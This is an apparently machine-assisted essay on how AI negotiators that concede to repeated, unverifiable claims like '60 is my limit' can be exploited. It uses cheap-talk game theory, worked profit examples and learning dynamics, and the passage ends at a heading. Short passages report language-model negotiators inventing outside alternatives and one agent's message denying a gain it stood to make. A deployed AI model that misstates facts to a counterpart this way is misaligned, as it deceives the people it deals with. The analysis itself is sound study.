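# Exploitability of AI negotiators that reward unverifiable insistence

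## What it means to reward unverifiable insistence

An AI negotiator is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that bargains over a price or other terms for a person or firm. It may concede just because the other side keeps repeating a demand, even when the demand adds no new facts and the other side loses nothing by repeating it. A negotiator that does this closes deals with people who really cannot pay more, but it also gives everyone else a reason to insist in the same way. Whether conceding makes or loses money depends on how many of them do so.

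The situation is common in consumer services. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist describes using Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Muse found a cheaper plan, similar to the current one, from the columnist's own internet provider. It then offered to phone the provider's hotline and "ask for the retention team". According to The Daily Dot's *This is crazy*, retention agents are employed to stop customers from cancelling. They offer targeted discounts or upgrades, often under strict performance goals. A provider with such a team has decided in advance to lower the price for some of the callers who talk about leaving, and it wants to give the lower price to those who really would leave.

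Asking for that team is standard advice. NerdWallet's *Use This Script to Cut Your Cell Phone Bill* recommends staying "polite but firm", restating the goal, mentioning a possible switch to another company, and calling back later if the first representative doesn't help. AI can now do the calling. Besides Muse, there is Grok Bot, which phones businesses for paying subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook*. Shibu (2026), in *‘There Were a Lot of Naysayers’*, reports that voice AI now answers about half of T-Mobile's customer service calls. Those are mostly routine inquiries, which are very different from haggling, but a price negotiation with software on both ends is now a realistic possibility.

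Some companies already let software grant discounts. In Tom's Guide's *I used AI to trigger subscription discounts*, a journalist had chatbots write a polite message saying that the price no longer fitted her budget. The message drew retention offers, though often she only had to click through to the cancellation page to get one. She doesn't mention anyone checking her budget. This is one person's account, it relies on what the chatbots told her about how retention systems work, and she had less luck with annual plans. Still, it is a clear case of a seller lowering its price in response to a particular phrase.

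### The terms

A party's reservation price is the worst price at which it still prefers a deal to no deal. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gives the example of a buyer who could get the good elsewhere for $2.00 and a seller who could sell it elsewhere for $1.00. Any price in between leaves both better off. Bargainers usually keep their reservation prices private. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) points out that neither side then knows whether there is a price both would accept. Each has to infer this from how the negotiation goes.

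An unverifiable claim is a statement, such as "60 is my limit", that the listener cannot check before deciding. Insistence, or costless firmness, means repeating or hardening a demand without new evidence and at no cost to the speaker. Both are forms of what economists call cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain that talk is cheap in the sense that it affects payoffs only through the listener's response. For example, a buyer can say "60 is my limit" at no cost and may save a good deal of money if the seller responds by lowering the price.

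A counterpart is constrained if it truly cannot pay more than it says, and flexible if it could. A flexible counterpart bluffs when it claims to be constrained. Language models already make similar statements. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models invented outside alternatives for themselves, and *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes an agent whose public message denied a gain it stood to make. Sellers do something similar. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?*, a seller with a reservation price of $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price".

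An obstinate type is a bargainer who never moves from a fixed demand. A seller who holds out against an obstinate buyer loses the sale, just as with a constrained buyer, so a bluffer can gain by pretending to be either.

An anchor is an opening offer that pulls the final price towards itself. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that the final deals of language-model agents depended heavily on such openings, and much less on how the parties valued what they were trading. Anchoring and insistence are easy to confuse in data. If a buyer opens at 60, repeats "60" five times and gets a low final price, the cause may be the opening, the repetition, or both, and we cannot tell which from the price alone.

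The last basic term is the concession policy, the rule by which a negotiator turns offers, messages and evidence into its next offer. A company can write one down ("after the second refusal, take off 10%"). If nobody writes one for a language model, its policy is whatever it tends to do. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes agents that frequently accepted unfavourable offers within the first few turns and revealed their own price limits. In effect, these agents had a very generous concession policy that nobody had chosen.

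### Evidence, costly signals and threats

Conceding to a firm counterpart can be reasonable, since firmness often comes with evidence the negotiator can check. Android Authority's *Verizon's new promo uses AI to allegedly give you a better deal* (2025) describes Verizon's "Bring your bill" tool, which analyses a customer's bill from a rival company and then matches or beats it. A customer who wanted to exaggerate the rival's offer would have to forge a bill. The columnist's call to the internet provider would have combined checkable evidence with insistence. The provider can look up its own cheaper plan, but not whether the columnist would really leave.

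For *Price Discrimination by Negotiation*, Byrne, Martin and Nah had actors make 336 scripted calls in March 2017 to bargain with electricity retailers in Melbourne. The retailers gave some discount in 93% of the negotiations. With the retailer, caller and date held fixed, the negotiated price was about 4% below the posted one, enough to cut a typical retailer's profit margin from 11% to 8% of the bill. The actors named a competing price that was a real market offer, and callers who named a lower one got lower prices. Byrne and colleagues assume that retailers could check the offer, since they watch each other's contracts closely. The experiment is therefore mostly about evidence, and it would be wrong to cite the 93% as the success rate of insistence.

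Other cases are harder to classify. In NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026), a Muse user named Bob Lindsey asks a store to match its own later sale price on shirts he has already bought. The store refuses. Muse then suggests wording for a "one-time courtesy exception", he tries again, and the store refunds $54.11. The store already had the sale price as evidence when it refused, and the second request seems to have added only a phrase. The store may have a courtesy rule that the phrase invokes, but if it doesn't, it rewarded him for repeating his request.

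A costly signal is an action that reveals something because it is hard to fake. In bargaining, the usual ones are delay and walking away. Anyone can say "I may switch", but switching takes effort and gives up the deal on the table. In the model that Byrne and colleagues adapt to their calls, the seller starts with a high price and rightly lowers it after a refusal. Buyers who value the deal most have the most to lose by refusing and waiting, so a refusal suggests a lower valuation.

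But waiting on the phone is a much weaker signal of how much a customer cares when a machine does the waiting, because the customer can spend that time doing something else. A user of another agent told CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* that it had saved her about 40 minutes on booking a single appointment. In newmoney's *Η νέα πραγματικότητα στην εξυπηρέτηση πελατών*, a Greek report on AI callers, a claims worker at a Californian insurer describes one that presses harder when it does not get its answers and stays on the line for a colleague who never comes. That caller was collecting information rather than bargaining over a price, but the same reasoning applies to negotiation.

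Threats to do harm are a separate matter. A customer who says "Lower my bill or I will flood your site with fake reviews" reveals nothing about what they can pay. They are demanding money to prevent a loss beyond that of the deal itself, which is all the provider would lose if the customer simply left.

### A seller with a cost of 40

Suppose a seller has a good that costs it 40 to supply. Of its buyers, 30% are constrained and value the good at 60, while the other 70% are flexible and value it at 100. The seller cannot tell them apart, and any buyer can say "60 is my limit". Buyers will pay any price up to their valuation, and a flexible buyer whose claim fails to lower the price pays 100.

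If the seller ignores the claim and holds at 100, it sells only to the flexible buyers and earns 60 on each of them, or 0.7 × 60 = 42 per buyer on average. Charging everyone 60 would earn only 20 per buyer. Suppose the seller instead asks for 100 but concedes to 60 whenever it hears the claim. If only constrained buyers make the claim, the seller earns an average of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 60 = 48, the maximum possible profit in this market. If every buyer makes it, everyone pays 60 and the seller earns 20 per buyer.

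Most cases lie between these extremes. Let *b* be the share of flexible buyers who bluff. Each bluffer pays 60 where an honest flexible buyer would have paid 100, so the average profit from conceding is

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × [(1 − *b*) × 60 + *b* × 20] = 48 − 28*b*.

This falls below 42, the profit from holding, once *b* passes 6/28, or about 21%. Out of 100 buyers, conceding brings in 30 constrained ones who would otherwise have left, at a profit of 20 each, for a total of 600. Each bluffer costs the seller 40, so 15 bluffers cancel that gain, and 15 is about 21% of the 70 flexible buyers.

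| Flexible buyers who bluff | Profit from holding at 100 | Profit from conceding to 60 | Constrained buyers among those who claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 48 | 100% |
| 3 in 14 (about 21%) | 42 | 42 | 67% |
| All | 42 | 20 | 30% |

The last column shows informativeness, meaning how far a message should change the listener's estimate of the speaker's reservation price. Before any talk, the chance that a given buyer is constrained is 30%. The claim raises that chance to 100% when nobody bluffs and leaves it at 30% when everybody does. In the middle row, two in three buyers who make the claim are telling the truth, so the claim more than doubles the chance that the buyer is constrained, but the seller still gains nothing by making a concession in response.

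A seller that refuses twice and concedes the third time only makes buyers insist for longer. It still can't tell constrained buyers from flexible ones, because both can repeat themselves equally well.

The 21% threshold depends on the numbers in this example. With a share *p* of constrained buyers, a cost *c*, and values *L* and *H* for the two groups, conceding earns less than holding a firm price of *H* when *b* exceeds *p*(*L* − *c*) / [(1 − *p*)(*H* − *L*)]. A streaming service can tolerate far more bluffing because one more subscriber costs it almost nothing. If the cost is 0 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold is about 64%. This may be part of why subscription companies offer retention discounts so freely. The threshold also depends somewhat on the assumption that refused bluffers always pay the firm price. If one in ten of them walked away out of pride, the threshold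 in the original example would rise to about 25%.

### Exploitability, and what has to be found out

Exploitability is how much a negotiator loses when its counterpart switches to the best response against its policy. A flexible buyer's best response to the conceding seller is to bluff, which saves the buyer 40. If all flexible buyers bluff, the seller's profit drops from 48 to 20, so the policy has an exploitability of 28. Holding at 100 has an exploitability of zero because nothing a buyer says changes the price, but it turns away 30% of buyers, all of whom would have paid more than the good cost. Charging everyone 60 also has an exploitability of zero but earns the seller only 20, so low exploitability shouldn't be the whole goal.

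A seller that tries conceding to buyers who have not learned to bluff will earn 48 instead of 42, so it will keep conceding. It is plausible that buyers would start out honest, since Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to doubt each other less, than game theory predicts. What happens next depends on whether buyers learn to bluff, and how fast. Each flexible buyer can gain 40 by bluffing, but must first discover that the claim works.

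Another question is whether the claim then becomes completely uninformative or still carries some information. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that, in the simplest case, where the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is, costless messages convey nothing in equilibrium. Real bargainers may stop well short of that point, and with these numbers the seller's profit depends on whether they stop above or below 21%.

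It is unclear whether anyone can design a concession policy that resists bluffers but still allows sales to constrained buyers, perhaps by making the discount depend on evidence or a costly signal. CBS News lists Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase among the businesses that have taken the blunter approach of banning AI agents from conducting transactions for consumers, which also shuts out agents acting for constrained buyers.

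## When a costless claim of firmness can carry information

When two parties negotiate only once and each understands the other's incentives, neither starts out naively honest. Economists analyse such a negotiation by looking for an equilibrium, in which neither party could do better by changing its behaviour and the listener's beliefs match what speakers do. For the seller with a cost of 40, there is no equilibrium in which the buyer rewards the claim "60 is my limit".

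### Why the claim fails in the example

The seller only ever wants to charge 60 (conceding) or 100 (holding). It could raise any price below 60 to 60, and any price between 60 and 100 to 100, without losing a buyer.

Suppose the seller holds its price at 100 when a buyer stays quiet, but lowers it to 60 with probability *q* when a buyer insists. A flexible buyer who values the item at 100 gains nothing by staying quiet. If they insist, they gain 40 when the seller concedes and can still pay 100 when it doesn't, so insisting is worth 40*q* on average. Even a 1% chance of a concession is worth 0.4, and insisting costs nothing, so every flexible buyer insists.

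The seller knows this. With every flexible buyer insisting, at most 30% of insisters are constrained.

Let *π* be the chance that a buyer who insists is constrained. Conceding earns the seller 20 for certain. Holding earns 60 from a flexible buyer and nothing from a constrained one, or 60(1 − *π*) on average, so conceding is better only when *π* is above two thirds. When *π* is 30%, holding earns 42 on average, so the seller holds. This contradicts the assumption that the seller sometimes concedes, so *q* must be zero.

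Conceding to quiet buyers doesn't help the seller either. If claiming to be firm and staying quiet had different chances of winning a concession, flexible buyers would choose the one with the better chance. At most 30% of the buyers behaving that way would then be constrained, so the seller should refuse to concede to them. If both behaviours had the same chance, at least one of the two groups would still be no more than 30% constrained. The seller should refuse to concede to that group, and since the chances are equal, both must be zero.

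Bayes' rule gives the seller's estimate for any share *b* of flexible buyers who bluff, assuming that all constrained buyers make the claim:

*π* = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*b*).

| Flexible buyers who bluff | Chance that an insister is constrained | Profit per insister from conceding | Profit per insister from holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 81% | 20 | 11.4 |
| 25% | 63% | 20 | 22.1 |
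| 50% | 46% | 20 | 32.3 |
| 75% | 36% | 20 | 38.2 |
| 100% | 30% | 20 | 42 |

The same update is easier to follow in odds. Before any talk, the odds that a buyer is constrained are 3 to 7, and the claim multiplies them by 1/*b*. The odds rise tenfold if one flexible buyer in ten bluffs, but don't change if all of them do. Repeating the claim doesn't raise the odds further, since bluffers can repeat it too.

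The behavior in the first two rows cannot last. If a seller knew that only 10% of flexible buyers bluffed, she would concede every time, and the other 90% would then want to bluff too. In the lower rows the seller holds, so a flexible buyer neither gains nor loses by claiming, and half of them might stay quiet out of habit. The claim would then carry some information, but only because the seller never acted on it. That information would also be fragile. Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, studies talk that is informative only because speakers are indifferent about what they say, and finds that it stops being informative when speakers have small private variations in what they want.

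### The general result

Farrell and Rabin give a quick test for whether a listener can believe a costless claim. They call a claim "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not when it is false. A buyer's claim to be constrained fails this test, because a flexible buyer also wants the seller to believe it. More generally, if all speakers want the same reaction from the listener, the listener can't learn anything from a costless message that would change that reaction, because every speaker would send whichever message worked best.

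Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, prove a version of this for two groups that each fear an attack by the other. Before they act, a member of one group can send a free reassuring message. Peaceful and aggressive senders both want the listener to hold back, the aggressive ones because they profit from attacking someone who does. Proposition 6 states that in every stationary equilibrium (one in which behaviour doesn't depend on the date) the messages are uninformative, and the listener acts as if there had been none. Adding any finite number of rounds of free messages changes nothing. Reassurance is nearly the opposite of firmness, but the proof only needs all senders to want the same response.

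Bargaining over a price is a little harder when the seller's cost is private as well as the buyer's value. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) study this case in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*. The buyer and seller exchange free messages for any fixed number of rounds, then the seller names a price and the buyer takes it or leaves it. They prove that, with a single good, every equilibrium has a counterpart in which the messages are uninformative and each side earns the same as in the original.

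This holds even when honest talk would benefit both sides. In one example, a buyer values a good at $100, $50 or $10, and the seller's cost is $40 or nothing. The buyer proposes to say "A" if the value is $100 or $10, and "B" if it is $50. If buyers kept to this code, the seller's expected profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's expected gain from $2.50 to $2.70. But a buyer who values the good at $50 would gain $24 on average by saying "A" and nothing by saying "B". The seller can work this out, so the code is useless.

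The theorem is consistent with sellers responding to some of what they hear. A buyer who values the good at 30 can truthfully tell our seller so, and the seller, whose cost is 40, may then decide not to quote a price. Both get nothing, as they would have if the buyer had said nothing.

The result assumes one good, one encounter, free messages, and a seller who names the final price. Most of the exceptions come from relaxing one of these conditions. The result does not imply that a seller must know how much a buyer values the good for talk to matter.

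### Small costs and a dislike of lying

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov suggest the smallest change, which is to attach a tiny cost to the reassuring message. The cost is lowest for peaceful senders who have seen nothing alarming and highest for aggressive ones. According to their Proposition 7, the message then becomes partly informative again. But the proof seems to have a gap. In it, the listener sometimes cooperates with a sender who then attacks, although a listener who foresaw the attack would not cooperate.

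The idea works in our example. Suppose a flexible buyer who lies feels discomfort equivalent to losing 2, while constrained buyers, who are telling the truth, feel none. If the seller concedes to 5% of claims, a flexible buyer's expected gain from bluffing is 0.05 × 40 = 2, which offsets the discomfort, so some may bluff and others not. If 21% of them bluff, the seller does equally well by conceding or holding. At these rates, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. All the flexible buyers would bluff if the seller conceded more often, and none would if it conceded less often, in which case it should believe every claim.

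A small cost of lying raises the chance that an insister is constrained from 30% to 67%, but the seller still earns 42 per buyer, the same as from ignoring the claim. Profit stays at 42 for any cost below 40, the amount a successful bluff saves the buyer. Above 40, bluffing stops altogether and profit rises to 48.

People differ in how much they mind lying, which helps the seller more. If at least 80% of flexible buyers would refuse to lie for a saving of 40 and the rest lie freely, the seller can concede to every claim and come out ahead. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser think such scruples matter in practice. A seller may well believe a buyer who says their spouse won't let them go above $500 for a bureau, because many people are uncomfortable making such things up. Barton finds that a slight dislike of lying can make talk informative when there are only two possible truths, as here, but not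 always when there are more. Real buyers have many different limits, and may understate theirs slightly instead of inventing one.

The cost also has to fall mainly on bluffers. A hurdle that costs everyone the same amount, such as a long form or a second phone call, can deter constrained buyers and let bluffers through. A constrained buyer who values the good at 60 gains nothing by getting it for 60, so even a cost of 2 is too much, while a flexible buyer who values it at 100 gains 40 and will still fill in the form. A company that gives discounts only to customers who make an effort may therefore be giving them to the people who need them least.

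### Partly shared interests

In the cases so far, the buyers' interests ruled out honest talk about their limits. The classic model of partly shared interests is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which Farrell and Rabin explain with a job applicant called Sally. Her employer wants to match her job and pay to her ability. Sally wants the employer to think she is somewhat more able than she is, because the pay is better, but she doesn't want a job she can't handle. If her ability is *t*, she would most like the employer to believe it is *t* + *d*, where *d* measures how far their interests diverge.

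A precise claim cannot work. If the employer took 0.1 off whatever she said, she would add 0.1. A vague one can. Suppose that ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that Sally can only say "low" or "high", with a cut-off at *a*. On hearing "low", the employer estimates her ability at the middle of the lower range, *a*/2. On hearing "high", it estimates (1 + *a*)/2. For the cut-off to hold, an applicant exactly at *a* must be equally happy with either estimate. If she minds errors in both directions equally, her ideal, *a* + *d*, must lie halfway between the two:

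*a* + *d* = (1 + 2*a*)/4, so *a* = 1/2 − 2*d*.

With *d* = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the two estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. An applicant with an ability of 0.2 wants the employer to estimate it at 0.3. She can't exaggerate slightly, because the only other message is "high", which would raise the estimate to 0.65. That is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so she truthfully says "low". As *d* grows, the cut-off falls, and at *d* = 1/4 it reaches zero and the talk carries no information.

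A buyer bargaining over price has no such reason to stop exaggerating. If the seller charges whatever they believe the buyer's limit is, the buyer does better when the seller believes it is 50 than when they believe it is 60. The buyer and seller share only an interest in reaching a deal. A buyer who convinced the seller that their limit was 35 would get no offer, because the good costs the seller 40.

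The parties' interests overlap more when they bargain over more than price. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser describe a dealer with one car, which cost $30 and is either red or blue. Half the buyers are sticklers, who would pay $40 for their favourite colour and nothing for the other. The rest are enthusiasts, who would pay $48 for their favourite and $46 for the other. If buyers say nothing, the dealer charges $46 and earns $8 on average. If buyers first say which colour they prefer, before they know which one the dealer has, the dealer charges $40 when the colour matches and $46 when it doesn't. The dealer's average profit rises to $9, and the average buyer's gain rises from $0.50 to $2.

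An enthusiast could name the wrong colour, but would then pay the low price for the car they like less and the high price for the one they like more. They gain $4 on average whether or not they tell the truth. A buyer who names a colour gets a lower price on one car only by giving up a lower price on the other, whereas a buyer who says "60 is my limit" gives up nothing.

The same logic applies to a job candidate who says that job title matters most and offers to leave salary where it is. Conceding on salary makes the candidate's firmness about the title more believable. A seller's AI could use this by asking a buyer to rank the terms of a deal before discussing any of them. Answering can hurt the buyer, however. In another example from Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, a seller of two goods asks which one the buyer values more. In equilibrium the buyer answers honestly, which raises the seller's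 expected profit from $335 to $339, entirely at the buyer's expense.

### When sounding reluctant puts the deal at risk

*Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the main counterexample for bargaining over a single price. In its model, the parties talk before they negotiate, and what they say can affect whether the negotiation goes ahead. Sounding reluctant brings a better price but a smaller chance of any deal. A party with little to gain can accept that risk, while one with a lot to gain may prefer to sound keen and accept a worse price. The talk itself is still costless, but its consequences differ between speakers.

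In our example, suppose that buyers who don't insist pay 90, while those who do get the good for 60 with probability *c* and otherwise get no deal. A flexible buyer gains 10 by staying quiet and 40*c* on average by insisting, so they stay honest only if *c* is at most 1/4. Constrained buyers can't pay 90, so they insist. If flexible buyers stay honest, the claim is perfectly informative because only constrained buyers make it.

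The scheme also costs the seller money. With *c* at 1/4, profit per buyer is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 1/4 × 20 = 36.5, less than the 42 it would earn by ignoring all talk and charging 100. No other price for quiet buyers does better than ignoring talk. If they pay *P*, the highest *c* that keeps them honest is (100 − *P*)/40, and the seller's profit is 0.55*P* − 13. Profit is greatest at *P* = 100, where *c* is zero and the seller charges everyone 100. Each unit off the quiet buyers' price costs the seller 0.70 and gains only 0.15 from constrained buyers. A seller with one good, one buyer and no private information does best to commit to a single price and refuse to haggle, a general point that Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser trace to work around 1980 by Riley and Zeckhauser and by Myerson.

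The scheme also depends on promises that the seller would rather break. Once the seller believes that an insister is constrained, it would rather sell for 60 and earn 20 than break off and earn nothing. But if it always sells, *c* is 1 and every flexible buyer insists. And once a buyer has revealed by staying quiet that they are flexible, the seller would rather charge them 100 than 90, which leaves them no reason to be honest.

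The risk that talks will break off is easier to believe when the seller's cost is also private. Suppose a quarter of sellers have a cost of 40 and the rest have a cost of 70, and the buyer can't tell which kind they face. A seller with a cost of 70 will walk away from 60, so a buyer who insists on 60 has a three-in-four chance of losing the deal, and no one has to bluff. The buyer also needs some say over the price, or the seller will take the whole gain from anyone who admits to being keen. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's theorem assumes that the seller alone names the price, so the counter-case doesn't contradict it.

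Field evidence indicates that some sellers make this trade-off. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) analyzes millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower than those for other items but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Backus and colleagues argue that some sellers use round numbers to show that they will cut the price for a quick sale.

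A rough calculation shows why sellers would choose differently. Suppose a round number lowers the final price by 10% and raises the chance of a sale by 20%. A seller who would otherwise get a price *P*, and to whom the item is worth *v*, does better with the round number if 1.2(0.9*P* − *v*) is greater than *P* − *v*, which is true when *v* is below 40% of *P*. So only sellers who are keen to get rid of the item would choose the round number.

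The sellers in this study, however, were signalling weakness, and they accepted lower offers in return for a better chance of selling. Their behaviour supports the idea that costless messages can carry information when a better price comes with a lower chance of a deal. It does not support conceding to a buyer who risks nothing by insisting.

### Why delay can say what words cannot

A seller whose words aren't credible may still be able to show firmness by waiting. Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (1992) starts from the same problem, that a party cannot just announce a strong position because "words must be backed up by actions". In his model, a deal loses value the longer the parties take to reach it. A buyer who values the good at *B* and gets it at price *p* after a time *t* gains *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>(*B* − *p*), where *r* measures impatience. To accept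 a little more delay, the buyer needs the price to fall at a rate of *r*(*B* − *p*), which is higher for buyers with higher values. Economists call this the single-crossing property, because the curves showing which combinations of time and price each buyer finds equally good cross only once for any two different buyers.

People with more to gain from a deal lose more by waiting. Suppose a month's delay destroys a tenth of a buyer's gain from the deal. A flexible buyer who expects to pay 60 would gain 40 and so loses 4 by waiting. A buyer who values the good at 62 loses only 0.2. The long form in the earlier example imposed the same loss on both buyers, which is why it deterred the wrong people.

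Suppose the seller offers the good for 90 now or 60 later. A flexible buyer gains 10 by buying now and would gain 40 by buying later. If delay reduces that later gain to a fraction *δ* of its value, they buy now as long as *δ* is at most 1/4. This is the same condition as for the risk of losing the deal. If delay reduces the seller's later profit by the same factor, its expected profit is again 36.5.

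Delay can earn the seller more than that if the seller is more patient than its buyers. When waiting costs the seller nothing, the same offer earns it 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41. If waiting destroys 90% of the buyer's gain, the seller can charge 96 now and earn 45.2, which is more than it earns by holding at 100. Delay is more profitable than holding only if *δ* is below about 21%, so waiting must destroy nearly four fifths of a buyer's gain. That is plausible for a hotel room tonight, but much less so for a broadband contract, where a discount next month is worth almost as much as one today.

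The delay also has to be credible. Once the flexible buyers have bought, the seller knows that everyone left is constrained and would like to sell to them at once. Flexible buyers foresee this and wait a moment for the lower price. Cramton describes a result by Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1986) for the case where the seller makes all the offers and buyers respond to each one without regard to earlier offers. As the time between offers shrinks to zero, the delay disappears, and the price quickly falls to what the seller would charge the buyer with the lowest value worth serving. In our example that price is 60, which reduces the seller's profit to 20 per buyer. The seller in the earlier proof could hold at 100 only because it named one final price. An AI seller that is able and free to send a new quote every few seconds is close to the worst case.

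Admati and Perry (1987) found a way around this, which Cramton extends to parties who are both unsure of each other's values. A party who receives an offer can wait as long as they like before making a counter-offer, and the other side cannot improve its offer in the meantime. In Cramton's equilibrium, both parties begin by waiting. The one with more to gain eventually makes an offer, and the length of the wait reveals how much the deal is worth to them. The other side then accepts or waits before making a counter-offer, which the first party accepts. They always reach a deal if one would benefit both, but the delay uses up some of its value. Cramton points out that this is only one of a continuum of equilibria, so it describes how rational parties could bargain without predicting that they will.

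The ban on improving one's own offer matters a great deal for an AI seller. If the seller responds to ten seconds of silence by asking "Would 90 work?", the buyer has won a concession without any real delay, and staying silent was as easy as claiming to be firm. If the seller waits for an answer, the buyer has to go without the good in the meantime. A buyer's own AI agent can do the tedious waiting on the phone, but its owner still has to go without the good.

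## How insistence spreads once counterparts learn that it pays

Buyers and sellers are more likely to learn by trial and error than to ignore "60 is my limit" from the start, as rational parties to a single negotiation would. A buyer hears that a phrase got a friend a discount, tries it, and keeps using it if it works. A seller keeps a discount policy as long as it seems to make money. This learning takes time, and buyers who insist can save a lot of money in the meantime.

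### The example as an evolving market

Suppose many buyers and sellers like those in our example repeatedly meet at random. Let *c* now be the share of sellers who concede to 60 when they hear the claim, while the rest hold at 100. As before, *b* is the share of flexible buyers who bluff.

A bluffer saves 40 whenever the seller concedes, so bluffing saves 40*c* on average. As worked out earlier, the seller's profit is 48 − 28*b* from conceding and 42 from holding, so conceding earns 6 − 28*b* more.

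A common model of what happens next is the replicator dynamic, in which a behaviour spreads faster the more it outperforms the alternative. It comes from biology, but Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, note that economists have since derived it from imitation and from simple reinforcement learning. In our example it gives

d*b*/d*t* = *b*(1 − *b*) × 40*c*

d*c*/d*t* = *c*(1 − *c*) × (6 − 28*b*).

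The first rate is positive as long as any seller concedes, so bluffing never declines. The second is positive only while *b* is below 3/14, or about 21%.

Suppose that 1% of flexible buyers bluff at the start and 10% of sellers concede. Conceding sellers do well at first, and their share rises to 35%. By then 21% of flexible buyers bluff, and conceding sellers start to earn less than the others. Their share falls, but bluffing keeps growing while any of them are left, and it levels off at about 75% as the last of them disappear. If half the sellers had conceded at the start, bluffing would have leveled off at 92%.

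At a 75% bluffing rate, the claim still carries a little information. But if a few new sellers keep arriving who haven't learned to hold their price, they give bluffers a small advantage over honest buyers, and bluffing slowly rises towards 100%. Sellers then make almost no concessions and the claim carries no information, which is the outcome the single-negotiation proof reaches immediately.

### A penalty for false claims

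Now suppose that each false claim carries an expected penalty *k*, perhaps because some sellers notice when a customer who insisted on 60 later pays 100, and refuse that customer's future claims. Bluffing is then worth 40*c* − *k*, so it becomes more common only when *c* is above *k*/40. Both shares stay constant if 3/14 of flexible buyers bluff and *k*/40 of sellers concede. With a penalty of 4, for example, 10% of sellers concede.

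Under the replicator dynamic, the market cycles around this point and never settles on it. When more than 10% of sellers concede, bluffing grows. Once bluffing passes 21%, conceding loses money and sellers abandon it. When fewer than 10% concede, bluffing no longer covers its penalty and declines, and once it falls below 21%, conceding is profitable again. If 20% of sellers are conceding as bluffing passes 21%, the conceding share will swing between about 4% and 20%, and bluffing between about 10% and 36%.

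A seller who tests the policy briefly could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on when the test takes place. Over a full cycle, conceding and holding both average 42. The sellers as a group also average 42, so a penalty of this size leaves them no better off, just as a mild dislike of lying did in the single negotiation.

The endless cycling comes from the replicator dynamic, and the market can settle down under other ways of learning. More generally, a penalty keeps some honest buyers in the market, and conceding is worthwhile only because of them.

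### Can cheap threats stay honest among animals?

Biologists have debated a similar problem in animal contests. In the 1970s, John Maynard Smith argued that a threat display that takes no effort and carries no risk could not reliably show how hard an animal meant to fight. If it did, animals that always displayed at full strength would win more contests and leave more offspring, until rivals stopped responding to the display. Peter Caryl reanalysed earlier studies of birds in 1979 and found that threat displays predicted retreat better than attack, which they predicted poorly. This fits Maynard Smith's argument.

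In 1985, Magnus Enquist published a model in which displays that take little effort stay honest, because a weak animal that pretends to be strong may have to fight one that is. In a simplified version, two animals compete for food worth 10, and half of all animals are strong. Each signals "strong" or "weak", and either signal takes no effort. If the signals differ, the animal that signalled "weak" retreats. If they match, the two fight, and evenly matched animals each win half the time and lose 2 through injury.

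An honest weak animal gets 5 − 2 = 3 against a weak rival and nothing against a strong one, for an average of 1.5. If it bluffs, it gets 10 against a weak rival, but a strong one defeats it in a fight and it loses *D*, for an average of 5 − *D*/2. Bluffing therefore does better than honesty only when *D* is below 7.

In Enquist's model, the strong rival imposes the penalty for bluffing. A buyer who bluffs in our example faces no such penalty, since at worst they pay 100, the same as an honest flexible buyer. The model therefore gives no reason to trust "60 is my limit".

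### When both sides can insist

In the cases so far, only buyers have insisted. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, consider a buyer and a seller of a house who can each insist on a better price or give way. If both give way, each gets 1. If only one insists, that party gets 1 + *g* and the other gets 1 − *g*, where *g* is between 0 and 1. If both insist, the deal is likely to fail, and each gets 0.

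Insisting is the better choice only if less than a share *g* of the other side insists. Suppose *g* is 30%, and 35% of buyers and 25% of sellers insist. Sellers then do better by giving way, and buyers do better by insisting. As more sellers give way, buyers gain more from insisting, and this continues until every buyer insists and every seller gives way. If the starting shares were reversed, every seller would end up insisting and every buyer giving way. Arigapudi and colleagues explain that markets reach one of these two states from almost any starting point if the better-paying behaviour always spreads.

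Small differences in early habits can therefore determine how a whole market bargains. If AI sellers start with a slight tendency to give way and buyers learn from experience, the buyers will come to insist, and the sellers will have good reason to keep giving way. No single seller could fix this by becoming firm, because it would only lose deals with buyers who insist.

The result changes when people judge the other side from a few encounters. Suppose *g* is 0.2 and nearly all sellers give way. A new buyer who looks at four sellers and happens to see one insist will estimate that 25% of sellers insist, and will decide to give way. Arigapudi and colleagues show that such errors can move a market from the one-sided outcome towards one where both sides often insist and deals often fail. This requires many people with small samples, some with larger ones, and a *g* that isn't too close to 0.5.

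### Why adapting encourages obstinacy

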